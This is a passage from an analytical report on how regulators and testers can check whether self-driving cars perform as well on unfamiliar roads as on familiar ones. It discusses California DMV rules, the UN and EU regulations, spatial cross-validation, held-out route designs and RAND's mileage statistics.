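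The clause doesn't specify how many of the 25,000 miles must be in the new area. It again requires miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", which could mean the whole enlarged domain. If a company that serves 350 square miles adds a district of 10 square miles and spreads its test miles evenly by area, the new district gets about 700 of them. The DMV may insist on more miles there.

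The minimum is also the same for the next suburb as for a city at the other end of the state. Driving models usually lose more accuracy in a new city than on new streets in a familiar one, so a fixed minimum is probably too high for some expansions and too low for others.

The DMV can also shrink an approved domain. On November 17, 2026, it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the order followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones. Waymo had opened its freeway service before the new rules took effect, so these incidents aren't evidence about the new mileage requirement.

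To have such a restriction lifted, a company must satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem. The rules set no mileage for this, so a company returning to freeways after a ban may have to drive more or fewer test miles than the 25,000-mile minimum for adding freeways as a new type of road, depending on what the DMV asks for.

### What the reports reveal about location

California has long required companies to report disengagements, but a count is of little use without the location. Published accounts of Tesla's 2016 filing, for example, give the total miles and disengagements, but not how many of either were on the route in the film. Outsiders therefore can't compare the car's performance on that route with its performance elsewhere.

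The new rules put more weight on system failures, hard braking and immobilisations. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away, in person or remotely. A robotaxi company with a deployment permit must report immobilisations and system failures every quarter. Only makers of privately owned cars may leave out the latitude and longitude.

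With coordinates, researchers could see whether failures cluster in newly added neighbourhoods. But to calculate a failure rate, they would also need the miles driven in each neighbourhood, and the quarterly mileage report gives only a total for each car.

The reports may also miss some of the mistakes that matter most on new roads. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. If the software picks the wrong lane with high confidence on an unfamiliar street and the test driver corrects it, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The operational data that an applicant for a driverless service must submit cover only test miles and the past year's collisions, hard braking and immobilisations, not disengagements.

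### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that sets common technical rules for vehicles, adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The regulation, listed as number 185 by the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The forum adopted a companion Global Technical Regulation at the same session. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the aim as common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

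The maker first needs a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding and controlling risks during development and use. It then writes a safety case, which assessors audit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion text requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, plus monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

Each kind of evidence can reveal something different about unfamiliar roads. In simulation, engineers can change a lane or a map thousands of times without danger, but the results are only as good as the simulator. On a track, they can stage hazards with real sensors and brakes, but a track has few layouts and the manufacturer may know them all. Real roads are more varied, but rare hazards may not occur during the test. Monitoring cars in use can uncover failures that earlier tests missed, but by then the public has already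 faced the risk.

An audit could connect these results to performance on new roads. If the safety case claims that a car can drive in any European town, for example, an auditor can ask which towns the maker left out of training and mapping, and how the car did there. A maker that claims only that its car can drive in one mapped district wouldn't need that evidence.

The method's strictness depends heavily on the auditors. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the session report.

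If the UN published a standard test route, every maker would map it and practise on it, and a pass would soon be no better evidence of how a car drives elsewhere than Tesla's film. But without a fixed test, the result depends more on which evidence the maker presents and how hard the auditors look for what is missing.

The published summaries list the kinds of test but not who picks the roads, whether the maker may map them first, or what it must show before entering a new region. They also don't mention tests with wrong maps or in varied weather, though a summary can easily leave out such details. Draft guidance from May 2026 covers simulation and safety cases in more depth. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes it as adding no new obligations, so it can't require a held-out route unless the regulation already does.

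The FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motor sport, welcomed the rules. But in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director calls them the start of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

### The European Union's limit on numbers

The EU has had rules for driverless vehicles since August 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. They use type approval, which means the authority assesses a design and the maker can then build vehicles to it. Supervised systems like the one Tesla tested on its six European routes come under other rules, including UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance.

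Until this year, makers could use the 2022 rules only for small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across the EU. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed this only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. The amendment took effect on March 24, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

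The official reasons for the change, reproduced by Europalov, describe valet parking as the first use for which the limit could be lifted, so robotaxis appear to remain under it. At 1,500 cars per type per year, registering as many cars of a single type as Waymo had in its whole fleet in May would take almost three years.

A limit on the number of cars, unlike a limit on area, protects the public by reducing how many cars have a fault that the approval tests missed, wherever they drive. But it provides no evidence about how well the cars handle new roads. It also doesn't determine who picks the test roads, whether the maker may prepare them, or what testing a move to another city requires.

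Lifting the limit for valet parking makes sense because cars move slowly in car parks and a mistake is less likely to kill someone. Transfer can still matter, because if a maker sells 100,000 of these cars, they could be used in many car parks its engineers have never seen, unless the approval is restricted to particular ones. Waymo's map-makers add stops in parking lots where the owner put up no sign, which suggests that a car park can be harder for a car to interpret than a street.

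### Approval for one area or a test of transfer

The best argument for approving a defined area is that the public faces the risk of the complete system, including its map, on the streets it serves. This argument applies to Waymo's service. Area approval also gives the regulator a simple way to respond to failures, as when the DMV took Waymo's cars off the freeways but left them on other streets.

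This approach slows companies down because every expansion needs new miles and a new decision. Covington warns them to allow time for this even when they change only their days of operation. A test of whether performance carries over could help companies as well as regulators, since a company that can show its cars do equally well in places it hasn't prepared might reasonably ask for a lower mileage requirement in the next city.

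Testing on roads picked by someone other than the maker is most important where the maker can't know which roads its cars will use, because a sample of roads then has to represent all the others. A private buyer may drive to another region the day after the purchase, and no maker can practise on every street there.

Area approval can also hide how poorly a car may drive when streets inside the area change. Suppose a new district has 250 miles of streets and the company drives 25,000 test miles there, or 100 passes. On the first pass, the test driver intervenes every 50 miles. The engineers then adjust the software and the map, and on the other 99 passes the driver intervenes every 1,000 miles. The average over all 100 passes is one intervention every 840 miles, which is close to what riders can expect as long as the streets stay the same. After a junction is rebuilt, the first-pass figure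 may be a better guide there, at least until the company updates its map.

A few hundred test miles on unfamiliar roads can reveal a large generalisation gap but not a small difference in crash rates, and a car that passes in three towns may fail in a fourth. Such a test also wouldn't replace testing in the service area, because the sample might not include local hazards. For a robotaxi confined to a mapped city, approval by area is better, provided the regulator also sees the results of first drives and of tests with an outdated map. A large number of miles on roads chosen by the maker is not enough to approve a car sold to drive anywhere.

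## Designing a test that shows performance transfers

To test whether performance transfers, testers have to drive the same car on familiar and new roads, keep everything else as similar as possible, and count every failure. DARPA's races had a secret course but no familiar one to compare it with, and Wayve drove in 90 cities without publishing how often its safety drivers intervened. A regulator or test laboratory could use existing methods to compare familiar and new roads and publish the intervention rates.

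### A claim and a list of familiar roads

The tester begins with a claim that the results could contradict. It might be that, by day and in any weather except snow, one version of the software driving without an HD map fails on at most 3 percentage points more trips in unfamiliar German towns than in familiar ones. This claim specifies which roads, conditions and map data belong in the test, which a vaguer claim such as "the car can drive in new towns" would leave open.

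The claim needs a margin, here 3 points, because a small test will rarely show a statistically significant difference even if the car drives much worse on new roads. The company should therefore have to show, with 95% confidence, that the gap is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, mentions it as a way to compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

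The developer then lists every road that it has mapped, driven, tuned the software on or used for training. The list must include roads that appear in recordings from customers' cars, data from partners and simulated scenes based on real streets. Each entry needs a position, a date and a direction of travel. Poh and colleagues counted a training drive as a visit to a place only if its heading was within 15° of the test scene's, since a street can look different from the opposite direction.

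A company with a large customer fleet may have recordings from almost every street in the country, so it has to choose its test areas in advance and delete any recordings from them before training. Some exposure to the test areas will remain untraceable, because many driving models build on image or language models that other companies trained on material from the internet. Gerstenecker and colleagues allow this kind of pretraining in Fail2Drive and call tracing it impractical.

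### Spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have argued for years about a version of the question of how far a test road should be from the nearest familiar road. They measure a forest in some places, train a model on the measurements, and use it to predict the rest of the map. In ordinary cross-validation, they divide the measured points at random into, say, ten groups, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) explains that this method is weak because a random division tends to split neighbouring points between the training and test sets. Spatial cross-validation assigns whole blocks of land to one set or the other.

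Testing a model on separate geographical areas instead of randomly chosen data can greatly lower its measured performance. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used data on 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model that predicts the mass of vegetation from satellite and climate data. The model explained 53% of the variation in the test data when the data were split into random groups, but 14% when they were split into 44 geographical clusters.

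They then tested the model on single points, removing all training data within a growing radius of each. The share of variation explained fell from 50% with no gap to about 15% at 50 km and almost nothing beyond 100 km. A second model, given only each point's coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate data had apparently helped the first model mainly by revealing each point's location, much as a shopfront can reveal a street to a driving model.

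*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts et al., 2017) recommends testing on separate blocks of data wherever nearby data points are related. Other ecologists object that this can be too harsh. If the measured points are spread evenly over a forest, the model only has to fill small gaps between them, so testing it 100 km from the nearest measured point is harder than the real task.

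*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) repeated a simulation from this dispute and found that each side was right in some cases. Testing on random groups made the model look too good when the measurements were clustered, while testing on separate blocks made it look too bad unless it had to predict for a new region. The paper recommends choosing test locations that are as far from the training data as the locations where the model will be used.

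The tester should weight a car's results by where customers will drive. Suppose a car fails on 2% of trips on familiar roads, 4% on new streets in a familiar district, 5% in other districts of the same city and 12% in a new city. A robotaxi that stays on familiar roads in its mapped district would fail on 2% of trips. A private owner who makes 70% of trips on familiar roads and 10% in each of the other three categories would see failures on 3.5%. The tester should also publish the four separate rates, because the 3.5% average doesn't show how much more often the car fails in a new city.

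### Drawing the routes and fixing the rules

An outside tester chooses the routes so that the developer can't favour easy streets. The tester could pick random starting points and destinations from a public road map and let an ordinary route planner connect them. The new routes are at the three distances in the example, and the familiar ones come from the developer's list. If a route includes roads outside the car's operational design domain, the tester replaces it and records the reason. The developer learns the new routes only on the day of the test, as DARPA's teams did.

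Before the first run, the tester also fixes these rules in writing:

- The software stays the same until the last run, and the developer receives no recordings before then.
- Each route has a set number of attempts, and the first attempt has its own line in the results.
- A run fails if the safety driver intervenes, the car hits something, breaks a listed traffic rule, or blocks a lane for longer than a set time. Help from remote staff counts separately.
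- A run that the team abandons counts as a failure unless the cause had nothing to do with the car.

Safety drivers can bias the result because they may take over sooner on unfamiliar streets. Using drivers who know neither set of routes would reduce this bias. Reviewers who don't know which routes were mapped can then judge from the recordings whether each intervention was necessary.

The tester then publishes every run, including the route, date, weather, software version and outcome.

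### Familiar or new, with the map on or off

A tester can switch off an HD map, but avoiding the effects of training and local tuning requires roads that the car wasn't trained or tuned on. Testing a car on both familiar and new roads, with the map on and off, gives four results. The table shows the share of failed runs for three hypothetical cars.

| Invented car | Familiar road, map on | Familiar road, map off | New road, map on | New road, map off |
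|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 11% | 12% |
| C | 2% | 6% | 5% | 15% |

All of these cars fail on 2% of runs on familiar roads with the map on, so a demonstration under those conditions can't distinguish them. A test on new roads without a map can't distinguish A from B either.

Car A depends on its map but on nothing else specific to the place, so its maker can expect the usual performance in a new district after surveying it. Mapping hardly helps car B, which fails on 11% of runs on new roads even with a map. Its good results at home come from memorised streets, local tuning or both, but these four figures aren't enough to tell which.

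Car C is probably the most realistic. Its map prevents 10 failures per 100 runs on new roads but only 4 on familiar ones, so no single figure describes the map's contribution. Car C's failure rate is 13 percentage points lower on familiar roads with the map than on new roads without it. If the tester adds the map first, the map accounts for 10 of those points and familiarity for 3. If the tester switches to familiar roads first, familiarity accounts for 9 and the map for 4.

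Testing a new road with the map on requires someone to survey it, which reveals the route. The tester should therefore do the runs without the map before the survey, and ensure that the survey team passes only the finished map to the car. Switching the map off must also remove lane data collected by customers' cars and any stored records of earlier drives. The results should list any map data that remains.

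Some cars can't sensibly drive with the map off. Autoware skips any traffic light that lacks the right map entry, so its failures with the map off would be weak evidence of how well its cameras could find lights. The tester can leave out the map-off runs for such a car and still measure how much worse it does on newly mapped roads.

No published test of a complete car appears to include all four combinations. Löwens and colleagues had most of what was needed on NAVSIM, where they replaced DrivoR's camera features with an HD map, but they tested only the camera version in the held-out city.

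### Matching the routes for difficulty

A higher failure rate on new routes is weak evidence that familiarity matters if the new routes are also harder. Suppose a car fails on 2% of simple routes and 10% of complex ones, whether or not the routes are familiar. If three-quarters of the familiar routes are simple and three-quarters of the new ones are complex, the car will fail on 4% of familiar runs and 8% of new ones, so familiarity would appear to halve the failure rate even though it has no effect.

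Within a familiar district, new routes could be too easy, because the streets that a developer has never driven there are likely to be quiet side streets. The tester should pair each new route with a familiar one that has a similar length, speed limit, number of lanes and number of unprotected turns, then drive both on the same day at about the same hour.

Matching routes on a list of features can still miss a difference, such as a badly placed hedge. A developer can avoid this by training its model twice, once without data from the north of a city and once without data from the south, so that each route is in an area that only one version was trained on. The comparison of driving models on the same unseen NAVSIM scenes used this principle.

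| Invented result | Northern routes | Southern routes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the north | 3% failed | 9% failed |
| Trained on the south | 7% failed | 5% failed |

The average failure rate is 4% on familiar routes and 8% on new ones. Each average includes the north and the south equally, so a difference in difficulty between the two halves can't explain the gap. The training sets should be about the same size, since otherwise one version may be better overall.

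### Weather, traffic, roadworks and old maps

Five conditions with two settings each, such as wet or dry and day or night, give 32 combinations, which is too many to test each one on enough routes. A better plan is to schedule the main test at random times across the whole domain, then run smaller tests that change one thing on the same stretch of road, like the paired routes in Fail2Drive.

To test the effect of rain, the team drives the same familiar and new routes in dry weather and again when it rains. If rain causes many more failures on the new routes than on the familiar ones, the car may be using its memory of familiar streets to replace markings it can no longer detect. The same comparison works for darkness and rush-hour traffic. Roadworks are easier to stage on a closed road, where the team can remove the warning sign or replace the cones with barriers between runs.

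To test how the car handles an outdated map, the tester can load an old version from the developer's archive and choose streets that have changed since. Artificial errors are quicker to make, but Nuro's engineers found that models that corrected them well still missed most real changes. The car should drive each changed site with both the old map and a current one, because a rebuilt junction may be difficult even with a correct map. The first runs should be on a closed road, since the old map may direct the car into a lane that no longer exists.

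The tester should record whether the car detected the map error, how far ahead it detected it, and what it did next. The test should also include streets where the map is right. Otherwise, a car that stops whenever its sensors and map differ slightly would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless in traffic.

### Why 200 runs may be worth only 19

Suppose the tester drives ten routes 20 times each. The 200 runs aren't independent, because a car that fails at an awkward junction will probably fail there again. The within-route correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if runs on the same route are no more alike than runs on different routes, and 1 if all the runs on a route have the same outcome.

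If 10% of all runs fail and ρ is 0.5, a run that follows a failure on the same route has a 55% chance of failing, while one that follows a success has a 5% chance. The design effect measures how much information the repetition wastes. With m runs per route, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect here is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. Dividing the 200 runs by 10.5 gives about 19, so the test provides about as much information about the overall failure rate as 19 independent runs. Repeating each route 1,000 times would barely help, because ten routes with this correlation can never provide more information than 20 independent runs.

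The number of routes also limits what a test with no failures can show. If a share f of all routes would produce a failure, the chance that ten randomly drawn routes produce none is (1 − f)¹⁰. This chance is about 5% when f is 26%, so after ten routes with no failures, the 95% upper limit on f is about 26%. The table shows the same calculation for other ways of dividing 200 runs among routes.

| Routes | Runs on each | Equivalent independent runs if ρ = 0.5 | Upper limit on failing routes if none fails |
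|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 26% |
| 20 | 10 | 36 | 14% |
| 50 | 4 | 80 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 133 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

A "failing route" is one that would produce at least one failure in the planned number of runs, so limits based on different numbers of runs per route measure different things. If the car fails on a route one time in ten, 20 runs would probably reveal a failure, but a single run probably would not. Repeating runs therefore helps find occasional faults on a route, while testing more routes is better for predicting how the car will perform elsewhere.

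The correlation of 0.5 is only an example. The tester can estimate the real value if there are enough failures. Without any failures to estimate it from, it is safest to count routes instead of runs. Poh and colleagues dealt with related scenes by resampling whole drives. They drew a random set of drives 2,000 times, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculated the result each time to see how much it varied. A road test could resample whole routes in the same way.

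Routes in the same city also form a cluster. If a car passes in three randomly chosen new cities, the upper limit on the share of cities where it would fail is 63%, however many routes it drove in each. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* recommends rotating which cities a model trains on and averaging the results, because scores depend heavily on which cities are in the training and test sets. Rotation also gets more information from a small number of cities.

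Detecting a small gap takes many more routes than detecting a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between car C's 2% on familiar roads and 5% on newly mapped ones, the tester would need nearly 600 routes of each kind, each driven once. Fewer than 100 of each would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 15%.

### RAND's mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to miles instead of routes. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the confidence C that n failure-free miles provide is:

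C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so they also calculated the mileage needed to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and the mileage needed to show that a car is 20% better than human drivers. The second mileage gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

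| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Fleets have grown since then. Driving at the same speed for the same hours, the roughly 4,000 robotaxis Waymo had in May 2026 could cover 275 million miles in under four months, but 11 billion miles would take them about 13 years. Waymo also drove much of its distance with paying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before it let the public ride.

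*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the formula above. It also matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because the calculation implies about 99 deaths over that distance.

A more serious limitation for new roads is that the formula has no term for where the car drove. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the formula assumes the chance of failure is the same in every mile and each mile is independent of the others. The test miles must therefore be representative of the miles that customers will drive. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers all American roads, so a fleet that drove 275 million miles in sunny suburbs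 would not show that it matches human drivers across the country.

Suppose a car has 1 serious failure per million miles on familiar roads and 20 on new ones. If 90% of the test miles are on familiar roads, the measured rate is 2.9 per million miles. If customers drive half their miles on new roads, their rate will be 10.5. Driving ten times as many test miles with the same mix would make the 2.9 estimate more precise, but it would not bring it closer to 10.5.

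The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change, but Zhao and colleagues note that software updates during testing can break this assumption. An update meant to improve the car might make it worse on some roads.

Their method reduces the test mileage needed by including evidence from before the road test, such as proof that a simple backup system will stop the car safely. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car's death rate is a hundredth of the human rate. The most cautious assumption consistent with this belief is a 10% chance that the car is barely worse than a human driver. Over 69 million miles, such a car would have a 47% chance of causing no deaths, compared with 99% for the safer car. If the test car causes no deaths over that distance, the assessor's confidence that it is the safer car therefore rises from 90% to about 95%.

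An assessor who starts out 10% sure would need 476 million miles. Because the required mileage depends so heavily on the starting belief, that belief needs good evidence. Evidence from familiar roads doesn't justify the same confidence about new ones, at least until a test on held-out routes supports it.

### Cost, public risk and used-up routes

The driving itself is affordable. With 200 familiar routes and 200 new ones at each of the three distances, each 10 km long and driven once with the map and once without, the cars cover 16,000 km, about a fifth of California's 50,000-mile minimum for a deployment permit. Mapping 6,000 km of new routes for a single test costs more, though a maker that sells a car without an HD map can skip the survey. The developer also can't train on data from the test areas until the test is over.

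Testing a car where it is likely to do badly puts other road users at risk, and removing the map or loading an old one adds to that risk. The team can start in a simulator and on closed roads. On public roads, it needs an alert safety driver and a rule for when to stop. If the team sets that rule beforehand, stopping early counts as a result. Alternatively, a person can drive while the software only plans, which is much safer but gives only an open-loop test.

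After a test on a held-out route, the developer has recordings of it and knows where the car failed, so the next test needs newly drawn routes. There are plenty of streets to draw from, but far fewer large cities. Keeping the routes and recordings secret helps, but a company can still submit many versions and advertise the best result. If ten versions each have a long-term failure rate of 5% and each drives 200 independent runs, the best will typically show a failure rate of just under 3%. The tester should limit the number of submissions and publish the results of all of them.

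No affordable route test can cover enough distance to count rare crashes. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's five cities, drivers would average 0.04 injury crashes over 16,000 km. The test has to count interventions and traffic violations instead, which are imperfect substitutes. Zhao and colleagues warn that fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean a safer car. One reason is that safety drivers may come to trust better software too much and fail to take over when they should.

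### Simulation, staged opening and monitoring

Simulation can show what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened. Engineers rebuild the scene from the recording without the intervention and see whether the car would have, for example, hit a parked van or corrected itself. They can also vary the scene thousands of times, such as by making a cyclist appear half a second earlier. Held-out routes can test the simulator itself. If it predicts few failures on a new route and the real car has many, there is little reason to trust its results for other new routes.

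Crash rates have to be measured in actual service, but a company can limit the risk by opening in stages. It might begin with a few dozen cars in one district, and add cars or streets only if the results stay within preset limits. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that the cars have fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars each driving 150 miles a day would cover that distance in under eight weeks. But even a fleet as safe as Waymo's average would have a 41% chance of at least one injury crash over those miles, so a single crash shouldn't automatically end the trial.

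Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind, along with rules that regulators revise as results come in. They also accept that some uncertainty will remain when the public starts using the cars, whatever methods a company combines.

Monitoring during service can reveal failures that a test of a few weeks misses, such as those in the first snow or at a junction that the city rebuilds a year later. The company should report failure rates separately for recently added streets. If failures on those streets are frequent at first and then decline, the company needs a longer trial before it carries passengers in the next district. A sudden rise on streets the company has served for longer would point instead to a software update, a change in the road or an outdated map.
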